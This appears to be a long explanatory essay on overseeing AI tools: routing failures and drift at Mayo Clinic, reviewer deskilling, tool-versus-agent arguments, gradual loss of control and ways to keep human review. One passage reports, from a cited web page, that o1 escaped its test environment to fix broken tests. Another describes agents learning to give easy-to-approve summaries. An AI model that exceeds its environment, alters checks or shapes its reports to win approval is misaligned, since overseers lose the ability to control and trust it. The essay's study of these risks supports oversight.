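Two of the Mayo tools stopped running. One traces nerve pathways in the brain and normally ran about 29 times a week. It stopped because someone had changed the text label on a type of MRI scan, and the routing software used that label to decide which scans to send to the tool. IT staff ran the tool on request until the team had corrected the routing rule. The other tool outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, and it stopped receiving scans after a change to the clinic's technical systems. Its original proponent pointed out that another model could do the same job, so the team retired it.

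In both cases the fault was in the routing, so testing the tools themselves would have found nothing wrong. A radiologist who saw no result could easily have assumed that the scan didn't need one.

A different chart, which counted how often radiologists clicked to accept, reject or send back the body-composition tool's results, showed an unexpected peak. A new user who wanted a kidney-stone tool's results had also been clicking on the body-composition results because of how the screen listed them. These clicks can put results into a patient's record, so the team explained the mistake to the user and improved its training materials.

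The slowest problem to solve involved a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Specialists corrected the tool's outlines with a median turnaround of 19 minutes, but when it failed they drew the outline from scratch and the median rose to 44 minutes. They reported many of the failures, but each one looked different. Only the annual review showed that most came from the very large, thin-slice images from a new kind of CT scanner. The tool often ran for over an hour on these images before failing, which was longer than the specialists needed to draw the outline by hand. The team stopped sending these images to the tool and began developing a new model.

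### Tools without a record of review

Mayo says people review the output of all 17 tools. Imaging specialists correct the output of four, and radiologists use accept, reject and send-back buttons for another four. Cook and colleagues say reviews of the remaining nine are not formally recorded.

The clinic therefore can't calculate an agreement rate for those nine tools, let alone a catch rate. If reviewers gradually stopped looking closely, the run counts would stay the same. The number of tickets might fall, but it would also fall if the tools improved. Disputed decisions would also be harder to reconstruct.

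This doesn't show that the reviews are poor. Some of the 17 tools remove noise from images or combine them, and a radiologist who reads the resulting image has in a sense reviewed it, even though there was nothing to accept. But the clinic could learn a lot from having a second person check 20 random outputs from each of the nine tools every quarter, or 720 a year. It has better evidence for three other tools, because it keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected and can measure how much they changed.

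### How tools decay

A tool can get worse without any change to its code. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as the new CT scanners at Mayo. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. If the government raises the income limit for a benefit, an applicant with the same payslip as before may now qualify, but a tool trained on old decisions will still flag them.

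The pool of applicants can also change. If a large factory closes, hundreds of its former workers may apply while their payroll records still show last month's wages. The income tool would flag many of them, even though it works as it did before.

People often adapt to changes that disrupt a tool. Breast-screening AI usually reads images that the X-ray system has already processed for display, and suppliers may adjust that processing for a particular clinic. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025) cites evidence that small, barely visible changes in processing can affect how well the AI works. A radiologist who saw nothing unusual in such an image would have no reason to warn anyone.

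Vendors' updates are more abrupt. A new version may be better on average and still change which cases reach a person, as the comparison of two versions of the mammography AI on Norwegian examinations showed. Mayo develops its own tools and can decide when to change them, but an office that buys its tools needs a contract that requires notice of every update and lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

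### When one tool's change upsets another

Suppose the office's text-extraction tool reads the pay before tax on each payslip, and the income tool compares that figure with what the applicant declared. The vendor then releases a new version of the extraction tool that makes fewer reading errors but reports pay after tax. The new version passes its own tests with a higher score. The income tool hasn't changed, but its comparisons are now wrong for everyone who sends a payslip.

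Even improving one tool can leave another with the wrong threshold. If the old extraction tool often misread handwritten amounts, the office may have raised the income tool's threshold to avoid false flags. Once the misreadings stop, that threshold is too high, and the income tool misses real discrepancies that a lower one would catch.

An office should test the whole chain when any part changes. It can run a fixed set of past applications through the old and new versions, compare the final flags, and have someone examine every application whose result changed. If 30 out of 2,000 changed, one reviewer could examine them in a day, at 12 minutes each. The office should also add recent cases to the set, or the test will gradually stop resembling its real work.

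### A minimal inventory

Nobody can test a chain of tools without knowing which tools depend on which others. An office needs at least seven facts about each tool and can keep them in a spreadsheet. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Text-extraction tool | Income tool |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (a named person) | Head of document handling | Official who sets thresholds |
| Purpose | Turn scanned letters and payslips into text | Flag gaps between declared and recorded income |
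| Version | 2.7 | 4.2, flags differences above 200 a month |
| Inputs | Scans from the office's two scanners | Application form, payroll file, extracted payslips |
| Dependants | Income tool, address tool | Combined score, reviewers' queue |
| Date of last check | 12 May, 200 documents read by hand | 2 June, 2,000 past applications |
| Condition for retirement | Over 1% of amounts wrong in two checks running | Fewer than 7.5% of flags right over a year |

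Anyone who wants to change a tool can use its "dependants" entry to see which other tools to test. Scanners, forms and shared data files should have this entry too. At Mayo, the people who changed the MRI label needed to know that a tool depended on it.

The office should set the condition for retiring a tool before it starts using it, because people who have spent money on a tool or built their work around it will find reasons to keep it. The 7.5% in the table is the invented office's break-even point for reviewing a flagged case. The income tool is barely above it, with five correct flags out of 64 (7.8%).

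### Bainbridge's irony

When the artery tool at Mayo failed, the specialists could still do its work. The argument that people in their position may lose that ability comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes industrial plants where machines have taken over routine control and operators remain responsible for abnormal conditions. Without the routine work that kept them in practice, the operators are least prepared when they are most needed. They get even less practice as the automation improves.

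*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to present-day AI and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, but narrow tools can also deprive reviewers of practice. A benefits reviewer who spends years checking income flags may become very good at dismissing false ones but forget how to find undeclared income in an unflagged file.

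Gan and Gan (2026) show in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that this can happen even in an organisation that plans sensibly. In their mathematical model, skilled people catch some errors that an automated checker misses. As the checker improves, extra skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. With a weak checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails, compared with 99.3% and 21.5% with a strong one. These figures come from a simulation with chosen values, so they show how the effect could arise but not how large it is.

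Aviation offers more direct evidence. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of manual landing performance than total experience. In another study, pilots who relied on automation kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If reviewing is similar, reviewers may still work through files quickly after their judgment has declined.

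### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

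The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients may have been at lower risk in ways that the adjustment missed, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on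 how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and part of those falls could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not fall, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than the others. Advanced adenomas are rare and often large, so a doctor who had become slightly less attentive might still find nearly all of them.

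The study leaves further doubt because doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. Either the AI failed to make up for the skill they had lost or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the study doesn't show which.

In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, which would be harmful only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need without AI. The Polish researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the medical literature and found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

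### What happened in Norway

A larger trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

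| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The two trials don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary.

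The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year, non-randomised study of 53 doctors in which those with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and those with low rates did not change significantly.

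These studies make it plausible that routine use of AI can weaken unaided performance, but they don't show that it usually does. The possibility is reason enough for an office to measure its reviewers' skill, and to protect that skill where doing so takes little time or money.

### Practice, rotation and training cases

Some regulators already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. An airline pilot must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Such rules are easy to check but measure practice rather than skill, so US reactor operators also take an annual operating test.

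The invented office could give its reviewers unaided practice with little extra work. It already needs to examine a random sample of unflagged applications, and reviewers could do this without seeing any tool's output. But a year's sample would include only about one unsound application per reviewer, so reviewers would learn what ordinary applications look like and get almost no practice at finding bad ones.

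Rotation moves people between assisted and unassisted work, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to counter both fatigue and loss of skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, alternating was not enough to prevent it. Rotation probably helps more when people move to a different job, such as hearing appeals, where they see the results of earlier decisions.

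Training cases can expose reviewers to problems they rarely see in ordinary work. An instructor can include a forged payslip, a mismatched record and an undeclared second job in one afternoon's cases, and tell reviewers straight away what they missed. Copies of real cases with seeded errors would serve for both training and testing. Like seeded tests, training cases cover only problems that someone has thought of, so the office should combine them with unaided practice on real files.

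To find out whether any of this works, the office has to test reviewers without the tools at regular intervals. Reviewers can find more unsound claims just by becoming stricter, so the office could use the same standard measure of detection as Gan and Gan, which separates skill from strictness:

d′ = z(share of unsound cases found) − z(share of sound cases wrongly refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Reviewers who find 75% of unsound cases and wrongly refuse 5% of sound ones have a d′ of 2.32. If a year later they still find 75% but wrongly refuse 15%, their d′ falls to 1.71. A manager who counted only the unsound cases they found would see no change.

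The office has to start retraining reviewers before a tool fails, because retraining after a failure protects nobody until it takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month (an invented rate), and new training takes four months to have an effect. By the fourth month they have 0.9³, or 73%, of the skill they started with, so they need to start with about 37% more than the minimum.

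### Work for beginners

The remedies above assume that reviewers once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of an ability through disuse and describes it as the easiest problem of its kind to fix in principle, by restoring the practice. Beginners who have always worked with the tools may never have developed the ability.

The evidence so far doesn't support keeping AI away from beginners altogether. The less experienced doctors in Norway did better with it and no worse afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six people, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those trained conventionally. In colonoscopy, however, a trainee using AI still handles the instrument and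 sees everything the camera shows.

In the invented office, the tools approve every unflagged application, so reviewers no longer see the straightforward files on which their predecessors learned the job. A trainee starts with flagged cases, nearly all of them false alarms, and could easily conclude that the job is to dismiss flags.

The office could give each new reviewer five complete files a day for the first three months and hide the tools' outputs until the trainee has written down a decision and the reasons for it. At 20 minutes each, the files would take 100 of the trainee's 360 minutes of daily review time. An experienced colleague would also have to go through some of them, which takes more time but gives the colleague a reason to read whole files.

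## Whether people keep control as tools improve

The invented office trains beginners and keeps its reviewers in practice because only a person may refuse an application. If its tools become much more accurate, a manager will eventually ask whether that rule is still worth the cost. AI safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about a larger version of this question, which is whether people would still control events if AI systems did most analysis better than they could.

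### Karnofsky's tool AI

One hopeful answer is to build systems that advise people and leave the acting to them. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Most software is not an agent pursuing a goal. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought the institute simply assumed that a highly intelligent machine would be such an agent.

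On his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution, however intelligent the system is. People usually call such a system tool AI. It doesn't have to be narrow, because a program that could answer any question would still be a tool if it only answered questions.

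Karnofsky also described how people might gradually give a tool more freedom. At first the tool would recommend collecting more data, and people would decide whether to do so. Developers could later remove the human check on a particular step once experience had shown that the step worked. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but an office that removed checks one by one could turn a tool into an agent without ever deciding to do so.

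Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of how to build agents safely, so the right response was to stop them with security measures. His reply may answer the institute, but it implies that tool AI will last only if something prevents people from building agents.

### Drexler's services and open agencies

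In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed many AI services in place of a single adviser. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Separate development systems produce and upgrade the services, so a translation service doesn't rewrite itself. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including creating new services.

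His main example is engineering design. One system turns a client's request into a technical specification, others generate, simulate and score candidate designs, and people choose what to build. Engineers can test each part separately. Competing services can propose designs and check one another's work for faults, much as independent reviewers do in ordinary engineering.

Drexler says these checks need diverse systems. Diversity is harder to achieve now that many products run on a few general models, and Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often share errors.

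He also argues that oversight adds value to a service instead of slowing it down, because a design that the client doesn't want has failed. This argument works well when the client is the person affected. But when the client is a benefits office, the people affected are the applicants, so a system could satisfy the office while refusing people who are entitled to the benefit.

Drexler did not claim that a world of services would be safe. People could use services to build dangerous agents or to do harm directly, and competition could produce services as seductive as junk food. Services might also interact in ways that resemble a single agent, a problem he left for further study.

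In 2023 he developed the idea into what he calls the open agency model, in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and further systems carry it out in limited steps while people monitor the results. He had expected specialised systems, but by then a single general language model could translate, summarise and write code. He thought his scheme still applied, because developers adapt general models to particular roles and can train or prompt them differently to propose plans or criticise them. But he accepted that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

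Because general agents are not very hard to build, engineering difficulty alone won't keep AI divided into services. The division will last only where organisations choose it or the law requires it.

### The competitive argument for agents

The best-known objection to tool AI comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It has four premises:

1. People usually want a result, and advice is only a step towards it.
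2. A person who must approve each step slows the work and, once the AI is good enough, makes it worse.
3. Some firms and armies will therefore remove that person, and their rivals will have to follow or lose.
4. Systems that learn to act also become better at analysis.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If a person takes up half the time of a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of trading. Gwern thinks this helps explain the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm, because a firm with few people in its process will struggle to stop a fault before the losses mount.

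The essay's example concerning accuracy is chess played by people and computers together. For some years, a person choosing among the computer's suggestions contributed a great deal to winning. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the addition of a person lowering performance when the AI alone did better than the person alone.

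The invented office can calculate when its reviewers would reach this point. In the table, only the tools' false-flag rate changes. Costs stay the same as before, and reviewers still confirm 75% of unsound cases and wrongly refuse 5% of sound ones. Each result is the daily gain or loss compared with paying everyone, after the cost of reviews.

| False-flag rate of each of the six tools | Share of flagged cases that are unsound | Value if a reviewer decides each flagged case | Value if every flag means refusal |
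|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | −2,700 | −290,000 |
| 1% | 24% | 11,900 | −47,000 |
| 0.1% | 75% | 15,600 | 14,600 |
| 0.05% | 86% | 15,800 | 18,100 |

Automatic refusal gives better results than the reviewers once about 78% of flagged cases are unsound. That threshold rises to about 88% if a wrong refusal costs 2,000 instead of 1,000. So the premise that people eventually make results worse can hold even in an office that cares about wrongful refusals, if the reviewers don't improve along with the tools.

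At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, however, the office has only about 29 cases to review each day, which would take one reviewer less than six hours. The office could easily afford to keep that reviewer, so the pressure to remove them would come from the accuracy figures. It would have to defend human review on other grounds, such as the applicant's right to a hearing.

Gwern argues that a system performs better if it can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute and which data to learn from. An agent can also match any tool by only reporting, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But many of the choices Gwern describes happen inside the computation or during training, which weakens the premise about analysis. A tool can choose which payroll record to read next without having permission to stop a payment. Developers may therefore have good reason to build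 tools that search and plan, but whether to let them act on applicants is a separate decision.

The essay *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning tool asked for the most effective plan could recommend that it be given the power to act, because it may be the best resource available to carry out the plan. If an office asked for the cheapest way to clear its backlog, the plan could well have the tool send the refusals itself. A manager can reject that plan, but it would be the best one by the measure the manager chose.

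Developers have commercial reasons to build agents too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them, and that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more like agents. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Drexler accepts part of the competitive argument. He expects AI to take control of actions where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or financial trading. But he sees little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because they allow more time and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. Even under pressure, he says, a leader could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice".

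A choice made that way keeps the person's formal authority, but the review could be almost nominal. His division between fast tactics and slow strategy also leaves out routine decisions about individuals. A benefit refusal can wait an hour, but the office handles hundreds of flagged cases, so it is tempted to automate more to cut costs than to decide faster.

### Losing control without a takeover

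Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control even if systems did what their developers trained them to do. He assumes that developers can more easily train a system to improve something measurable than to achieve what people really want. For example, a police force wants less crime, but what it can measure is reported crime. As systems become more powerful, they get better at improving the measure in ways that don't serve the aim. Organisations use them anyway because the results look good, and people gradually lose the ability to notice and correct the difference.

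Suppose an office uses a tool to write refusal letters, and the vendor tunes it to reduce appeals. The new letters might explain decisions better, or they might make an appeal seem hopeless. The office's manager would see the same fall in appeals either way. Keeping the tool narrow doesn't solve this, because even a narrow task can have a bad measure of success.

Drexler concedes that effective oversight isn't enough, because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm. His remedies include monitoring after deployment and services that search proposals for bad consequences and report them to users and regulators. He also recommends judging advice by the results expected if the client follows it, rather than by whether the client accepts it. These measures would help if the checks looked at something other than the original target. In the office, that would mean reopening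 refusals that nobody had appealed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from single systems to whole institutions, which people could lose control of without any AI system seizing power. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence even where nobody intends to serve them. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to respond to them. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder to regain in others, for instance when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the government.

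Drexler thinks senior decision-makers will probably keep their authority unless others force them out. Even if he is right, that doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, because a minister can keep control of strategy while most citizens lose their bargaining power. A better reply is that people have influence for reasons besides their work. Pensioners, for example, have considerable political influence in many democracies because they vote. But votes only help if elected governments can still control the institutions that matter.

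Most of these premises are empirical, and evidence could strengthen or weaken them.

| Premise | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People make results worse once AI is good enough | Trials of AI alone against AI with trained reviewers | Vaccaro and colleagues support it, but most of their participants had no practice or feedback |
| Organisations that keep people lose to those that don't | Comparisons of similar firms with different rules | Probably true in fast trading, but a benefits office has no rival for its applicants |
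| Measures drift further from aims as systems improve | Comparison of each measure with an independent check over several years | Plausible, and any office can test it on its own targets |
| Institutions serve people mainly because they need them | The treatment of people whose work an institution doesn't need | Mixed, and hard to separate from the effect of voting |

### Agents at work in 2026

The strongest AI systems are now general models that call other software and act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Organisations already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. A program that searches ten databases in this way and then only reports would also count as an agent, so an office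 also needs to ask what the program may do without a person's approval.

McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. These figures support the premise that organisations will choose agents when they can, but they are much weaker evidence that people have lost control. McKinsey's figure doesn't show which of the agents' actions need approval, and Anthropic's is its own rating of work that people supervise. Still, a general model that leads part of AI development is hard to place in a scheme that separates products from the systems that develop them.

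Reid and colleagues explain that agents have progressed fastest in software because programs can check the output and errors appear quickly, which gives developers a clear signal for training. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the work. Benefit decisions are closer to law, because a wrongful refusal may be discovered months later or never. The success of coding agents therefore doesn't show that an agent could soon replace a benefits office's reviewers.

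They also describe failures that arise when one organisation's agents deal with another's. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. It can no longer control them all when its agents share a platform with those of other organisations, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. If applicants start using agents that adjust a claim until it resembles those the invented office usually approves, the office can change its own tools, but it can't inspect or stop the applicants' agents. This is one form of the interaction problem that Drexler left open.

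### How developers oversee agents

Software developers have had more practice than most people at directing agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

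Developers put a lot of effort into planning. They divided work into small pieces, argued with the agent about its plan and sometimes wrote the most important code themselves. They rarely watched the agent work. This partly resembles the open agency model, in which people choose a plan and software carries it out, though here the developers also helped write the plan.

Reviewing the result was harder. One developer who wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, spent quite a while working out code they hadn't written. When an agent fixed one fault, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

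To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One participant compared two agents' answers and felt more confident when they agreed, which is risky if the agents make the same errors. Another shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. But some developers were much stricter, and one read and approved every line.

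Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow fully. That seems fair for a prototype, where a mistake does little harm. But a benefits reviewer who relied on a tool's summary in the same way could deny someone benefits because of another person's payroll record. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks, so people who supervise agents on longer tasks may behave differently.

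### When oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes this worse. The same person uses the agent and oversees it, so they must approve a stream of requests while trying to get a job done. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention. The agent's logs are long and technical, and may not accurately describe what it did. These problems add to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

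They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers who treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well may train it on approvals from tired people. The agent could then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken the next review. Approval is the measurable proxy that Christiano warned about.

The invented office could create a similar problem without any agents. If one reviewer decides each case, a day's 300 reviews lead to about 29 refusals, about 14 of them wrong. If the vendor then retrained the income tool on those refusals as examples of unsound claims, nearly half the examples would be mislabeled. If tired reviewers wrongly refused 10% of sound cases instead of 5%, about two-thirds of the examples would be mislabeled.

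Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs someone to follow and authorise a series of actions. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that training and better design can't overcome the difficulty. Their case rests partly on developers' own accounts and early studies, and nobody has shown that the feedback loop occurs in practice. The evidence on loss of skill among doctors is mixed.

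### Signs that advice has become a decision

An organisation might never formally transfer a decision from its staff to a tool, but its working practices could change while the policy and the signature on the letter stay the same. Two of the signs in the table, about review time and requests for evidence, come from Mitchell and colleagues. The examples come from the invented office.

| Sign | Example | What it suggests |
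|---|---|---|
| Work starts before the decision | The office prints refusal letters overnight, before anyone opens the cases | The reviewer can only interrupt a decision already under way |
| Review time doesn't rise with difficulty | A disputed income record takes as long as a change of address | Reviewers may be checking the form and not the facts |
| People ask for less evidence when more is at stake | Reviewers open fewer payroll records for large claims | They may be relying on the tool most where an error costs most |
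| The tool offers one option | The screen displays "refuse" with no case for paying | The tool has already made the choice between alternatives |
| Plans assume that flags are right | Next year's budget allows for almost no rejected flags | Managers have a reason to discourage disagreement |
| Nobody can work without the tool | Staff have no procedure for a week without the income tool | The manager can't realistically withdraw it |

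Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, review times may become more even because a new screen has made difficult records easier to read. Several signs together would justify a fuller test with seeded errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring also puts staff under surveillance, and that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to improve their scores on it.

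### Measures that could hold the line

Technical limits on a tool are the most dependable. If the income tool's account can't send letters or stop payments, a busy manager can't turn it into an agent by changing a setting. The office could require the design owner to approve every new permission, and let each one expire after six months unless someone justifies renewing it. This would reverse the tendency to remove checks one at a time and never restore them.

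A tool's permissions should depend on how each action affects the applicant. A tool could request a missing document on its own, but a person would have to approve a refusal. Reviewers would then have fewer approvals to give, which matters if constant requests wear them down.

For the decisions that remain, the office could borrow from Drexler's scheme. One tool would set out the evidence for refusing an applicant, and another would look for reasons to pay. The second tool would preferably be built on a different model and be able to read the original records. The reviewer would see both arguments before choosing. This would take longer than accepting a single recommendation, and a persuasive but wrong argument for paying could also mislead people. The office should therefore test the arrangement on past cases first.

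Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing a system not benefit from approving its output, and that organisations drop targets that reward volume. Organisations should also keep reviewers' approvals out of vendors' training data unless an independent investigation has confirmed them.

Managers need to practise withdrawing tools as well. Without any tools, the invented office could fully review only a quarter of its applications, so it can't switch them all off in an emergency. It could turn off one tool for a day each quarter to find out which decisions stop. It should also write down in advance what it would do if all six failed, such as paying claims by default and investigating a sample later.

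A public office can adopt all these rules without losing business, but a private insurer that adopts them may lose customers to a rival that has no human reviewers and offers cheaper policies. A law that binds every insurer removes much of that disadvantage, as California's SB 1120 does for denials of care. Gwern accepts that regulation can slow or stop the move to agents but expects the pressure to continue. Insurers could lobby to repeal such a law, but they would have to argue for repeal in public, whereas a single company can remove its reviewers without telling its customers.
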